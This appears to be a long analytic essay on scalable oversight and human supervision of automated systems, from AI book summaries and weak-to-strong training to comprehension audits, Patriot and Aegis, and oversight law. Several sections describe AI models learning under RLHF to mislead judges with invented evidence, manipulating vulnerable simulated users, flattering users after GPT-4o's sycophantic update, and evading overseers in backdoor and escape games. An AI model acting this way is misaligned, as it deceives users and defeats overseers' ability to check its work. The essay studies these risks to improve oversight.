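If a task is too large for anyone to judge, developers can split it up. Jeff Wu and his co-authors at OpenAI did this with whole books in 2021. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. At each level, people judged a piece of text short enough to read, so they could train the model without having read the book.

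This assumes that a good answer to every part adds up to a good answer to the whole. The book summaries suggest that a lot can get lost. People who had read the books thought that about 5% of the model's summaries were as good as an average human one. GPT-3, which wrote them, was weak by current standards, and that may explain much of the result. But some errors do not appear in any single part. Summaries of two chapters can each be accurate but miss that the narrator contradicts himself between them, and two functions in a program can look harmless separately but create a security hole together.

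Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, divide the judging among specialists instead. A cardiologist who cannot identify a rare disease may still be sure it is not a heart disease. Their method needs multiple-choice questions with a specialist for each option. The tester picks a specialist at random for each question and asks whether that specialist's option is the answer. The usual reply is no, which rules out that option.

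The tester then counts how often the AI avoided the rejected option. That share, q, is higher than the AI's real accuracy because a wrong answer can also avoid the option that the specialist ruled out. A simple correction gives the accuracy:

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If an AI avoids the rejected option on 95% of four-option questions, its accuracy can be estimated as 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%, without anyone knowing the right answer to any of them.

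The estimates were right on average but noisy. On one set of medical exam questions, a model's accuracy was 92.67% when estimated from 300 rejections and 92.66% when measured with the full answer key. On a broader exam the average was also close, but three runs differed a lot. The tester needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections to be as precise as with n correct answers, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy, so less accurate models require more rejections. For the 85% model above, the tester needs about 3.4 times as many rejections as correct answers. With 16 options and a model that is right a fifth of the time, roughly what Yin and colleagues found when they asked a model to classify Japanese companies by industry, the tester needs about 71 times as many.

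The researchers used the known answers to simulate the specialists, so the specialists never made a mistake. Real specialists would make mistakes, and the correction would magnify them. In the four-option example, if 2% of the rejections ruled out the right answer, the estimated accuracy would fall from 85% to about 80%.

The method was also designed to grade an AI overall. To check one diagnosis, a hospital should instead ask the specialist in the disease the AI named. Asking specialists at random is useful because the hospital can reuse their replies to test any other model.

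### A weak teacher and a strong pupil

Collin Burns and his co-authors at OpenAI asked how much it matters if the judgements stay poor. A strong model may already know how to do a task, in which case the weak supervisor only has to show it which task to do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

1. Train a small model, the teacher, on correct answers.
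2. Have the teacher label new questions, with whatever mistakes it makes.
3. Train a large model, the pupil, on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The researchers then calculated the share of the performance gap that the pupil recovered:

(pupil's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

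Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, the pupil 82%, and the copy trained on correct answers 90%. The pupil has recovered (82 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 60%, of the gap. It makes fewer errors than its teacher, but it still makes 18 in every 100 answers, and training on correct answers would have reduced that to 10.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model trained by a teacher at the level of GPT-2, released four years earlier, typically recovered about a quarter of the performance gap between them. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers where it disagreed with the teacher. But when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, student models recovered only about 10%. This is worrying because predicting human preferences is a standard step in training chatbots.

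The method assumes that the teacher's mistakes are harder to learn than the truth. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but if the teacher always approves of confident answers, the pupil can learn that rule instead, and a more capable pupil will learn it better. Human judges make mistakes of this kind. Researchers can't use the gap measure to detect the problem, because calculating the best possible accuracy requires correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks where people most need help.

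### When the system pulls further ahead

Most of these trials used only a few judges and systems, so they provide little evidence about what happens as the gap between judge and system widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this without human participants by having AI models of varying strength play four games against each other. In each game, one model was the overseer and the other tried to get past it.

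The researchers described ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If a player's rating is d points below the opponent's, the expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

so a gap of 400 points leaves the weaker player with about a 9% chance. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with that rating. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer.

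| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

These figures already account for a strategy in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Each smaller gap is easier to handle, but every check has to succeed. If each of five checks works 90% of the time, all five work together only 59% of the time. In the backdoor game, a single check has better calculated odds once the gap is large.

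Debate looks best in the table, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. Engels and colleagues still see promise in it because better judges were more accurate, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. This is encouraging if the judge can be improved, but much less so if the judge is a person whose abilities are more or less fixed.

The numbers are rough. The 10% figure for hidden faults in code comes from the fitted lines. In the games, even the strongest attackers got past the weakest inspectors only about half the time, and smarter attackers mostly wrote faults that worked rather than faults that were harder to spot. The wargames took place in a story narrated by another model, which introduced a manipulable scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma in 12% of the transcripts. Votes for chatbots reflect charm as well as ability. I would put little weight on any particular figure,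 but the general decline is hard to explain away, and only a very favourable task would reverse it.

### What a mathematician can check

Mathematics ought to be such a task. Finding a proof can take years, while checking one means going through it step by step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI gave mathematicians a great deal to check when it published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by a model it had not released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results.

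Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a language for writing every definition and step precisely enough that a computer can check them. The checking program follows fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions.

The human judge can then skip the proof, but someone still has to read the statement and confirm that the formal theorem is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose a model claims to have proved something about every even number, but its formal definition of "even number" covers only the number four. Lean would accept the proof, but anyone who read the definition would see the problem. Definitions in advanced mathematics can take a specialist to check, but they are much shorter than the proofs. Lean also cannot check whether a result is new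 or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

In August, OpenAI showed that a model's work can be fully checked by the time it is published. It released ten results with a 249-page manuscript, and Quartz reports that the formal proofs contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step they have not proved. In September, the company claimed a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

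Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors, and some did. It withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

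Experts found the error that led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical studies, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), so weaker judges can evidently catch a stronger system's mistakes when the work is open to inspection. The number of remaining errors is unknown. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae also reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal check.

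Some papers are hard even to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, written by a mathematician for Information Age, reports that a senior colleague of hers tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". The model may have been right, or it may have failed to follow a stronger model's work, and a reader who cannot follow the proof either has no way to tell which.

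The number of results also makes them hard to check. If each family has one main result, about 215 had no formal check. If refereeing each one took two weeks, a specialist would need more than eight years to get through them all, while the model produced each with the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. The unformalised manuscripts fit that description fairly well, although the unreadable ones may be early examples of output that experts can't understand.

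Developers can also train a model to write solutions that people can follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a strong model for solutions to school mathematics problems that a much weaker model could check. People with limited time also became better at checking its solutions. However, the strong model solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct. Bainbridge had the same trade-off in mind when she suggested that computers should decide by methods a person can follow.

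Few other jobs have a checker like Lean. A program can check a proof because the proof's correctness doesn't depend on facts about the world, but no program can check whether a building is still a military base or whether a patient should have surgery. If mathematicians, even with a perfect checker for part of their work, still face years of refereeing, people who supervise AI in jobs without one will have a harder time.

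### Learning what the judges miss

Unlike the automated aids that pilots and air defence crews supervise, language models are tuned to produce roughly what their judges tend to approve. This tuning can change which errors remain.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and judges catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes every kind of error that the judges caught and leaves the rest.

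| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle errors | 50 | 45 |
| Share of all errors that judges catch | 50% | 18% |

The model now makes half as many errors, so it is a better aid. Its judges have kept in practice and are as skilled as before, but they catch fewer than one in five of the remaining errors. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

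In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and co-authors trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of rewarding answers that people prefer. People then had three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about stories and their solutions to programming problems. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. People's rate of approving wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs.

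The researchers had not told the models to mislead anyone. On the stories, the trained model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming problems, it wrote incorrect code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried. The models were small and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may differ for a company's best model and its expert reviewers. But the model is under the same pressure whenever the answer a judge would approve is not the right one.

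Training a model on approval can also teach it to treat people differently. Marcus Williams and his co-authors (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. A supervisor who checked a random sample of conversations would have seen mostly good behaviour.

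OpenAI met a milder version of this problem in its own product. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and agreed with almost anything. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in automatic tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had correctly said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on figures that measured approval and released it anyway.

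This makes training supervisors harder than it would be if the aid never changed. An instructor can teach judges to recognise invented evidence, and their better judgements will then improve the next model. But that model's training will favour whatever errors the judges still miss, and someone else will have to find those errors before an instructor can teach the judges to recognise them.

### One model marking another

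Developers increasingly use AI models to judge other models' answers. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model judges answers against a list of written principles, and its verdicts replace many human ones. Bodkin and colleagues say that nobody has documented a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production. That seems too strong if AI feedback counts as scalable oversight, but it is fair for debate and most of the other methods.

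The shift from human to AI review is also happening informally. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon as saying that staff have "really no choice" but to have another copy of the company's Astra model read Astra's output. He thought people had still been reading the code one or two model generations earlier.

A second copy of a model can catch slips, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that comes from a misconception both copies share. Different models share mistakes too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and co-authors measured how often pairs of models made the same mistakes, allowing for each model's accuracy. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for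 accuracy. Strong models learned more from weaker models whose knowledge differed from their own.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and co-authors, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

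As a rough illustration, suppose a system and its AI checker are each wrong on 5% of 10,000 questions, or 500 each. If their errors were independent, the checker would be right on 475 of the 500 questions the system got wrong. If their errors had a correlation of 0.60, the figure Shi and colleagues found for two leading models, it would be right on only 190.

Even so, that checker would do better than the 85% accurate person in the earlier calculation, who was right about only 106 of the 500 errors, so a company would be foolish to refuse the AI's help. But a third model is likely to miss the same 310 errors the checker misses, and a vote among ten similar models could make people far more confident in an answer without making it much more likely to be right. The person may be right about some of those 310, which is a reason to keep a less accurate judge who makes different mistakes.

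## Oversight that does not depend on outjudging the aid

A supervisor who is less accurate than the aid but makes different mistakes is worth keeping, but still has to form an opinion on every case. Organisations can also supervise an aid without judging each case. They can limit where it acts, send some cases to people instead, check its results over thousands of decisions, or test whether people understand what it has produced. These methods still need competent people, though they often need different skills from a supervisor at a console, and more time.

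### Limits set in advance

An organisation can decide beforehand where, when or on what an aid may act. After the F-18 shootdown in 2003, for example, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its approval, a restriction that did not require the crews to get better at reading radar tracks.

Whoever sets such a limit has to know roughly where the aid is reliable, and something other than the aid has to show when conditions leave that range. "Fire automatically only at ballistic missiles" is a poor limit if the computer decides what counts as a ballistic missile. A ban on firing into a particular air corridor during set hours is better because people can enforce it with a map and a clock, though it does not protect a friendly pilot who strays out of the corridor.

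Limits on an aid's use also erode when the aid does well. The Army first told Patriot units not to use automatic mode, then saw it succeed in the Gulf War. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 official guidance had made automatic engagement the default.

Their study also describes how Tesla relied mostly on drivers' attention to supervise its Autopilot. The system steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In 2016 a driver who had ignored several alerts died when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to make the alerts more prominent and to suspend persistently inattentive drivers from using the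 feature. Four months later the regulators were investigating whether the changes had worked. After the 2016 crash, U.S. accident investigators had recommended confining such systems to the conditions they were designed for, which a car could do partly by checking which road it was on.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes that when AI agents write software, people approve a project's main decisions and the agreements between its parts, and automatic checks compare every change with them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes a week. If reviewers can read 100 of them and catch 80% of the faulty ones they read, they will catch only 8% of all the faulty changes. An automatic check can cover all 1,000, but only against rules that somebody has kept up to date.

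That is difficult. Gholinejad examined 452 popular public code repositories, nearly half of which had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the median file that named locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations could not be found. A missing location doesn't prove that an instruction is wrong, and he reports no measured benefit from his tool. But a faulty change can pass a check against an outdated rule, much as an outdated database supported the strike on the school in Minab.

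### Giving each case to whoever is better at it

Zerilli and his co-authors recommend a complementary coupling of person and machine, in which the organisation divides a decision into parts and gives each part to whichever of the two does it better. The person doesn't monitor the machine's part, and in many cases may not see its output. The machine therefore has to be extremely reliable at its part.

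One example is New Zealand's public accident insurer, which received about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. It planned to let an algorithm approve simple claims, such as a cut that needed stitches. The algorithm checked that the claim was complete, tried to match the accident to a known type, and then used 12 million past claims to estimate how likely the claim was to be accepted and how complex it was. It passed anything doubtful to staff and could never decline a claim.

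This is a clever design, because the algorithm's worst mistake is a payment to someone who was not entitled to it. It also suits an unusually easy job, in which a program that accepted every claim would have disagreed with the insurer's decisions only about 4% of the time.

Dividing the cases is harder when nobody can easily tell which kind a case is. The hypothetical aid from earlier was right on 99% of 9,900 common cases and 40% of 100 rare ones. Suppose a supervisor was right on 95% of the common cases and 80% of the rare ones. The table shows what happens if the organisation tries to send only the rare cases to the supervisor.

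| How well the sorting works | Errors on common cases | Errors on rare cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting: the aid decides everything | 99 | 60 | 159 |
| Perfect sorting | 99 | 20 | 119 |
| Finds 70% of rare cases, misroutes 2% of common ones | 107 | 32 | 139 |
| Finds 30% of rare cases, misroutes 5% of common ones | 119 | 48 | 167 |

Even mediocre sorting reduces the rare errors, which may be enough to justify it if those are the errors that kill people. But poor sorting increases the total number of errors, and in the last row the supervisor also has to judge 525 cases instead of 100.

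The people in this arrangement have to be good at their own share of the cases, which will often be the hardest ones. They may struggle to learn this if the machine has taken all the easy cases that newcomers used to practise on. Zerilli and his co-authors suggest passing some tasks back and forth between person and machine to maintain people's skills, but only where the two are about equally good. Nobody in this arrangement routinely looks for errors in the machine's share, so the organisation needs another way to find them.

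### Checking results over many cases

Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseeing single outputs in real time from two slower kinds of oversight. In systemic oversight, developers or designers look at results over days or weeks and then retrain the system or change how people use it. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces laws and contracts. Overseers who look at many cases together can find problems that no single case reveals, such as a gradual loss of accuracy or worse treatment of one group.

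The British Post Office scandal shows how much an organisation can miss by taking cases one at a time. Faulty accounting software showed money missing from local branches, and Kahn and colleagues put the number of sub-postmasters wrongly prosecuted as a result at 736. A court hearing one case might have had trouble proving the software wrong. But anyone looking at all the cases could have asked why so many people who ran post offices had apparently started stealing, even without being better at accounting than the software.

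Auditing outcomes requires some statistics and a reliable way to find out afterwards what the right answer was. Suppose an aid makes 10,000 decisions a month with a 1% error rate. Auditors who check 500 of them at random should find about five errors. If they raise the alarm when they find ten or more, they will have a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate then doubles, they have a 54% chance of noticing in any one month and about a 90% chance within three. After three months the aid will have made about 300 extra errors, so this kind of audit mainly protects the people affected by later decisions.

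The audit works poorly for rare disasters, where one extra error is too many, and for decisions that prevent anyone from seeing whether they were right, such as a judge's decision to detain a defendant. It also achieves nothing if managers ignore it, and by most accounts the Post Office ignored plenty of warnings.

### Comprehension audits

In the newest proposal in this area, from October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits that would test supervisors at companies that use AI to develop their next AI models. They argue that a person's approval means nothing if that person does not understand the work. Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. By the company's definition, a human supervises, corrects and approves that work, but the definition does not require the human to understand it.

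Each audit examines one contribution, a piece of research that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new way of training a model. The people who directed the work answer for all of it, even if hundreds of AI agents did most of it. The procedure has six stages:

1. Outside auditors with expert technical knowledge spend time in the company learning its systems, much as a new engineer would.
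2. They follow its experiments, code and planned releases, and watch for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. Within a fixed budget, they choose contributions to audit, some at random and some because the work is important or looks poorly understood.
4. They study a contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice, question the team and grade its understanding.
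5. The company responds to the findings, and can appeal to a review board.
6. The board and the auditors look for trends, compare how strictly different auditors grade, and revise the standards.

The meeting resembles an oral examination and lasts up to about ninety minutes. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. They may use an AI assistant to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after approving the work. The company proposes who attends, but the auditors check the list against the project's history and can call others.

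At least one person has to give an adequate answer to each important question. The team needs to understand the design, the software's behaviour and the research process thoroughly, and to know the findings and their analysis well. It does not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

Auditors give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline to fix gaps, or a failure. One critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team has fixed the gap and the auditors have confirmed the fix. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases. If a team does not meet the auditors in time, the same pause applies until it does. Restrictions stay in force during an appeal. The company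 may not punish individuals for what they failed to know.

If a share f of contributions would fail, and the auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With f at 5%, the same 17 audits would find none about 42% of the time. The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the 99% chance would fall to about 90%.

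These people need to follow the AI's work well enough to explain it, which is easier than being better researchers than the AI, but the audit tests little more than that understanding. In one of the paper's two invented examples, a team that took a shortcut under deadline pressure passes because it understands the system, including the part it put off. (An AI model, Claude Fable, wrote the first drafts of both examples.) Under the grading rules, an error of scientific judgement likewise doesn't count as a failure of comprehension. A team could therefore pass if it understood an experiment but believed its wrong conclusion.

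A team might also cram, or repeat an AI's explanation fluently enough to convince the auditors. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and unexpected follow-up questions to expose this. They also admit that few outsiders have the expertise to audit, and that those who do may depend on the audited company for income or access. If AI research eventually becomes too difficult for anyone to follow, an honest audit will stop the research. Competing companies would then face great pressure to lower the standard.

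Evidence of a problem comes from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%, and human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by more than half. That suggests each line gets less attention, though by a rough calculation the total number of comments per contributor may not have fallen. Excluding accounts that submitted code in bulk, another person reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, and this share hardly changed over the period. The share was only somewhat lower for changes that did show signs of AI use.

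No company has tried the audits. The proposed pilot would involve at least 22 of them over three months and take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 of the staff's. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no problems, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the test was too easy. A company could find out by having the auditors also test a few people who had only read about the project the night before, a form of fault insertion for auditors. If those people passed, the test would need to be harder.

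### Patriot and Aegis

An organisation's rules and habits also influence deference. Kahn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compare how the Army ran Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis, a similar air defence system for ships.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer proposes, person fires | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" setting |
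| Computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" setting |
| Usual practice | Automatic mode by default | Several sailors help identify a track, even with the automation on |
| Training | Rote drills, fast reactions, trust in the system | Warnings that parts of the system may fail |
| Disaster | Two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003, three dead | Iranian airliner shot down in 1988, nearly 300 dead |

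The Army's and Navy's systems could do much the same things, so the Army's habit of trusting the computer was a choice. The Navy's choice did not prevent a worse disaster. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew of the USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, reported a military aircraft descending. If the crew had believed the screen, everyone on the aircraft might have survived.

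Kahn and colleagues conclude that organisational policies play a significant role in automation bias. This is plausible, but two services with one disaster period each cannot show how large the effect is. The systems also differed in crews, surroundings and threats, and nobody has compared how often each service correctly fired or held fire. A fair test would put similar crews through the same scenarios under each service's rules.

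The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote is from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it cannot show how that crew had learned to treat the system. Its advice also differs less from the Army's than the comparison implies. Under the manual, sailors should consider that a missing identification signal may mean faulty equipment and send aircraft to look, but if time is short, they must assume that the contact is an enemy. A crew following that rule might well have fired on the Tornado.

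The study barely covers who could change the settings, which matters a great deal for keeping people in control. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes Aegis automation as rules a crew sets in advance to carry out the captain's intentions. On Patriot, the officer whose order led to the F-18's loss seems not to have been thinking about which mode the batteries were in. A captain who has approved the rules for firing may be less likely to forget them, but neither the book nor the study tests this.

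### What the law assumes

Many laws take it for granted that a capable person will be present. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
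- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are sensible, but the Act cannot ensure that anyone is able to meet them. Remaining aware of automation bias, for example, may help very little, since a warning alone did little for the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment.

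The high-risk rules are not yet in force. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 does not cover a European army's Patriot batteries.

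In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs such weapons. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that training teach operators the system's limits under realistic conditions. The United States has said that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning and does not require a person to control the weapon by hand. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch the system on, and against what targets.

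That reading makes the directive more realistic than Article 14, since it doesn't depend on anyone outjudging a computer in a few seconds. It also makes the rule very hard to break, because a commander who turns on automatic mode out of habit could claim to have exercised appropriate judgement, just like one who had studied the airspace carefully. The directive also waives an additional review by senior officials for some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot and Aegis, which are roughly that kind of weapon, have both killed people by mistake.

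### Does a human check legitimise a bad system?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defined precisely. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask, and that the policies therefore make matters worse. Officials can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its errors, then blame that person when the algorithm fails.

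Green illustrates this with a Wisconsin case about a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. The state's supreme court worried about the program's errors but let judges use it if they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. He points out that this is contradictory, because if the program may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court still has to decide whether it is good enough.

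Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to give detectives a tool that was nearly always wrong.

Green is persuasive about such cases, but his wider claim that oversight rules make bad algorithms acceptable rests on examples and officials' statements. Nobody has measured how many of these systems governments would have rejected without the promise of a human check. He also cites an exception to his claim about people's abilities, in which child welfare workers in Pennsylvania overruled many of an algorithm's errors.

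His alternative is institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is suitable and test whether people can oversee it, first in experiments with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would also have to approve its use. This demands less of the person overseeing the algorithm and more of officials, who need to understand experiments and be willing to reject a popular tool. An agency could still meet these requirements with a weak test or a consultation that nobody reads.

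If the tests show that the human check does not work, there is a case for removing it. Supervisors who add more errors than they catch do harm, and their presence may falsely reassure people. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would serve affected people better than a right to a human one. Green rejects a blanket removal of human oversight. But he accepts decisions made primarily or solely by algorithm where the algorithm is trustworthy and the case needs little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse.

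Removing the supervisor's check makes sense where the organisation has measured its effect and found that it increases errors. The organisation would then have to admit that the system is automatic, and could no longer blame a clerk for its mistakes. But a supervisor who is useless at judging single cases may still be the only person who can stop the system during a breakdown or listen to someone it has treated unfairly. The organisation should find someone else to do those jobs before it removes the check.

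### Authority without greater accuracy

People can also have good reasons to keep control that are unrelated to accuracy. A surgeon may know far better than a patient what an operation will do, but the patient decides whether to have it. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for concluding that someone should be in charge because they know more. Raz's theory of authority supports deferring to experts on many questions, but he made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than getting the best answer.

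Gholinejad applies this idea to software agents. In his view, even an agent that forecasts the results of a choice more accurately than the engineers do does not thereby gain the right to make that choice. The project's owners answer for its costs, its risks and its obligations to users, so they should decide how to trade these off. He labels this an opinion and is promoting a tool built around it, but the distinction between predicting and deciding is sound. Whether a radar track is a missile is a question of fact, which a computer may answer better than a person. But people who can be held responsible should decide how many friendly aircraft an army will risk to stop one missile.

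This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a more accurate machine should also choose the goals, but it is a poor reason to ask a supervisor to check the machine's facts, because the right to decide does not make anyone better at spotting errors. Leaders also need to know what their choices will lead to. If they learn this only from the aid, it may in effect make the choice for them, so they too need some independent basis for judging the consequences.

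Responsibility should therefore fall on the people who had a real choice. A general who decides to run a battery in automatic mode has time to read the test results, ask for more, or refuse. A lieutenant with ten seconds and one screen has the authority to stop a shot but very little basis for deciding whether to do so.
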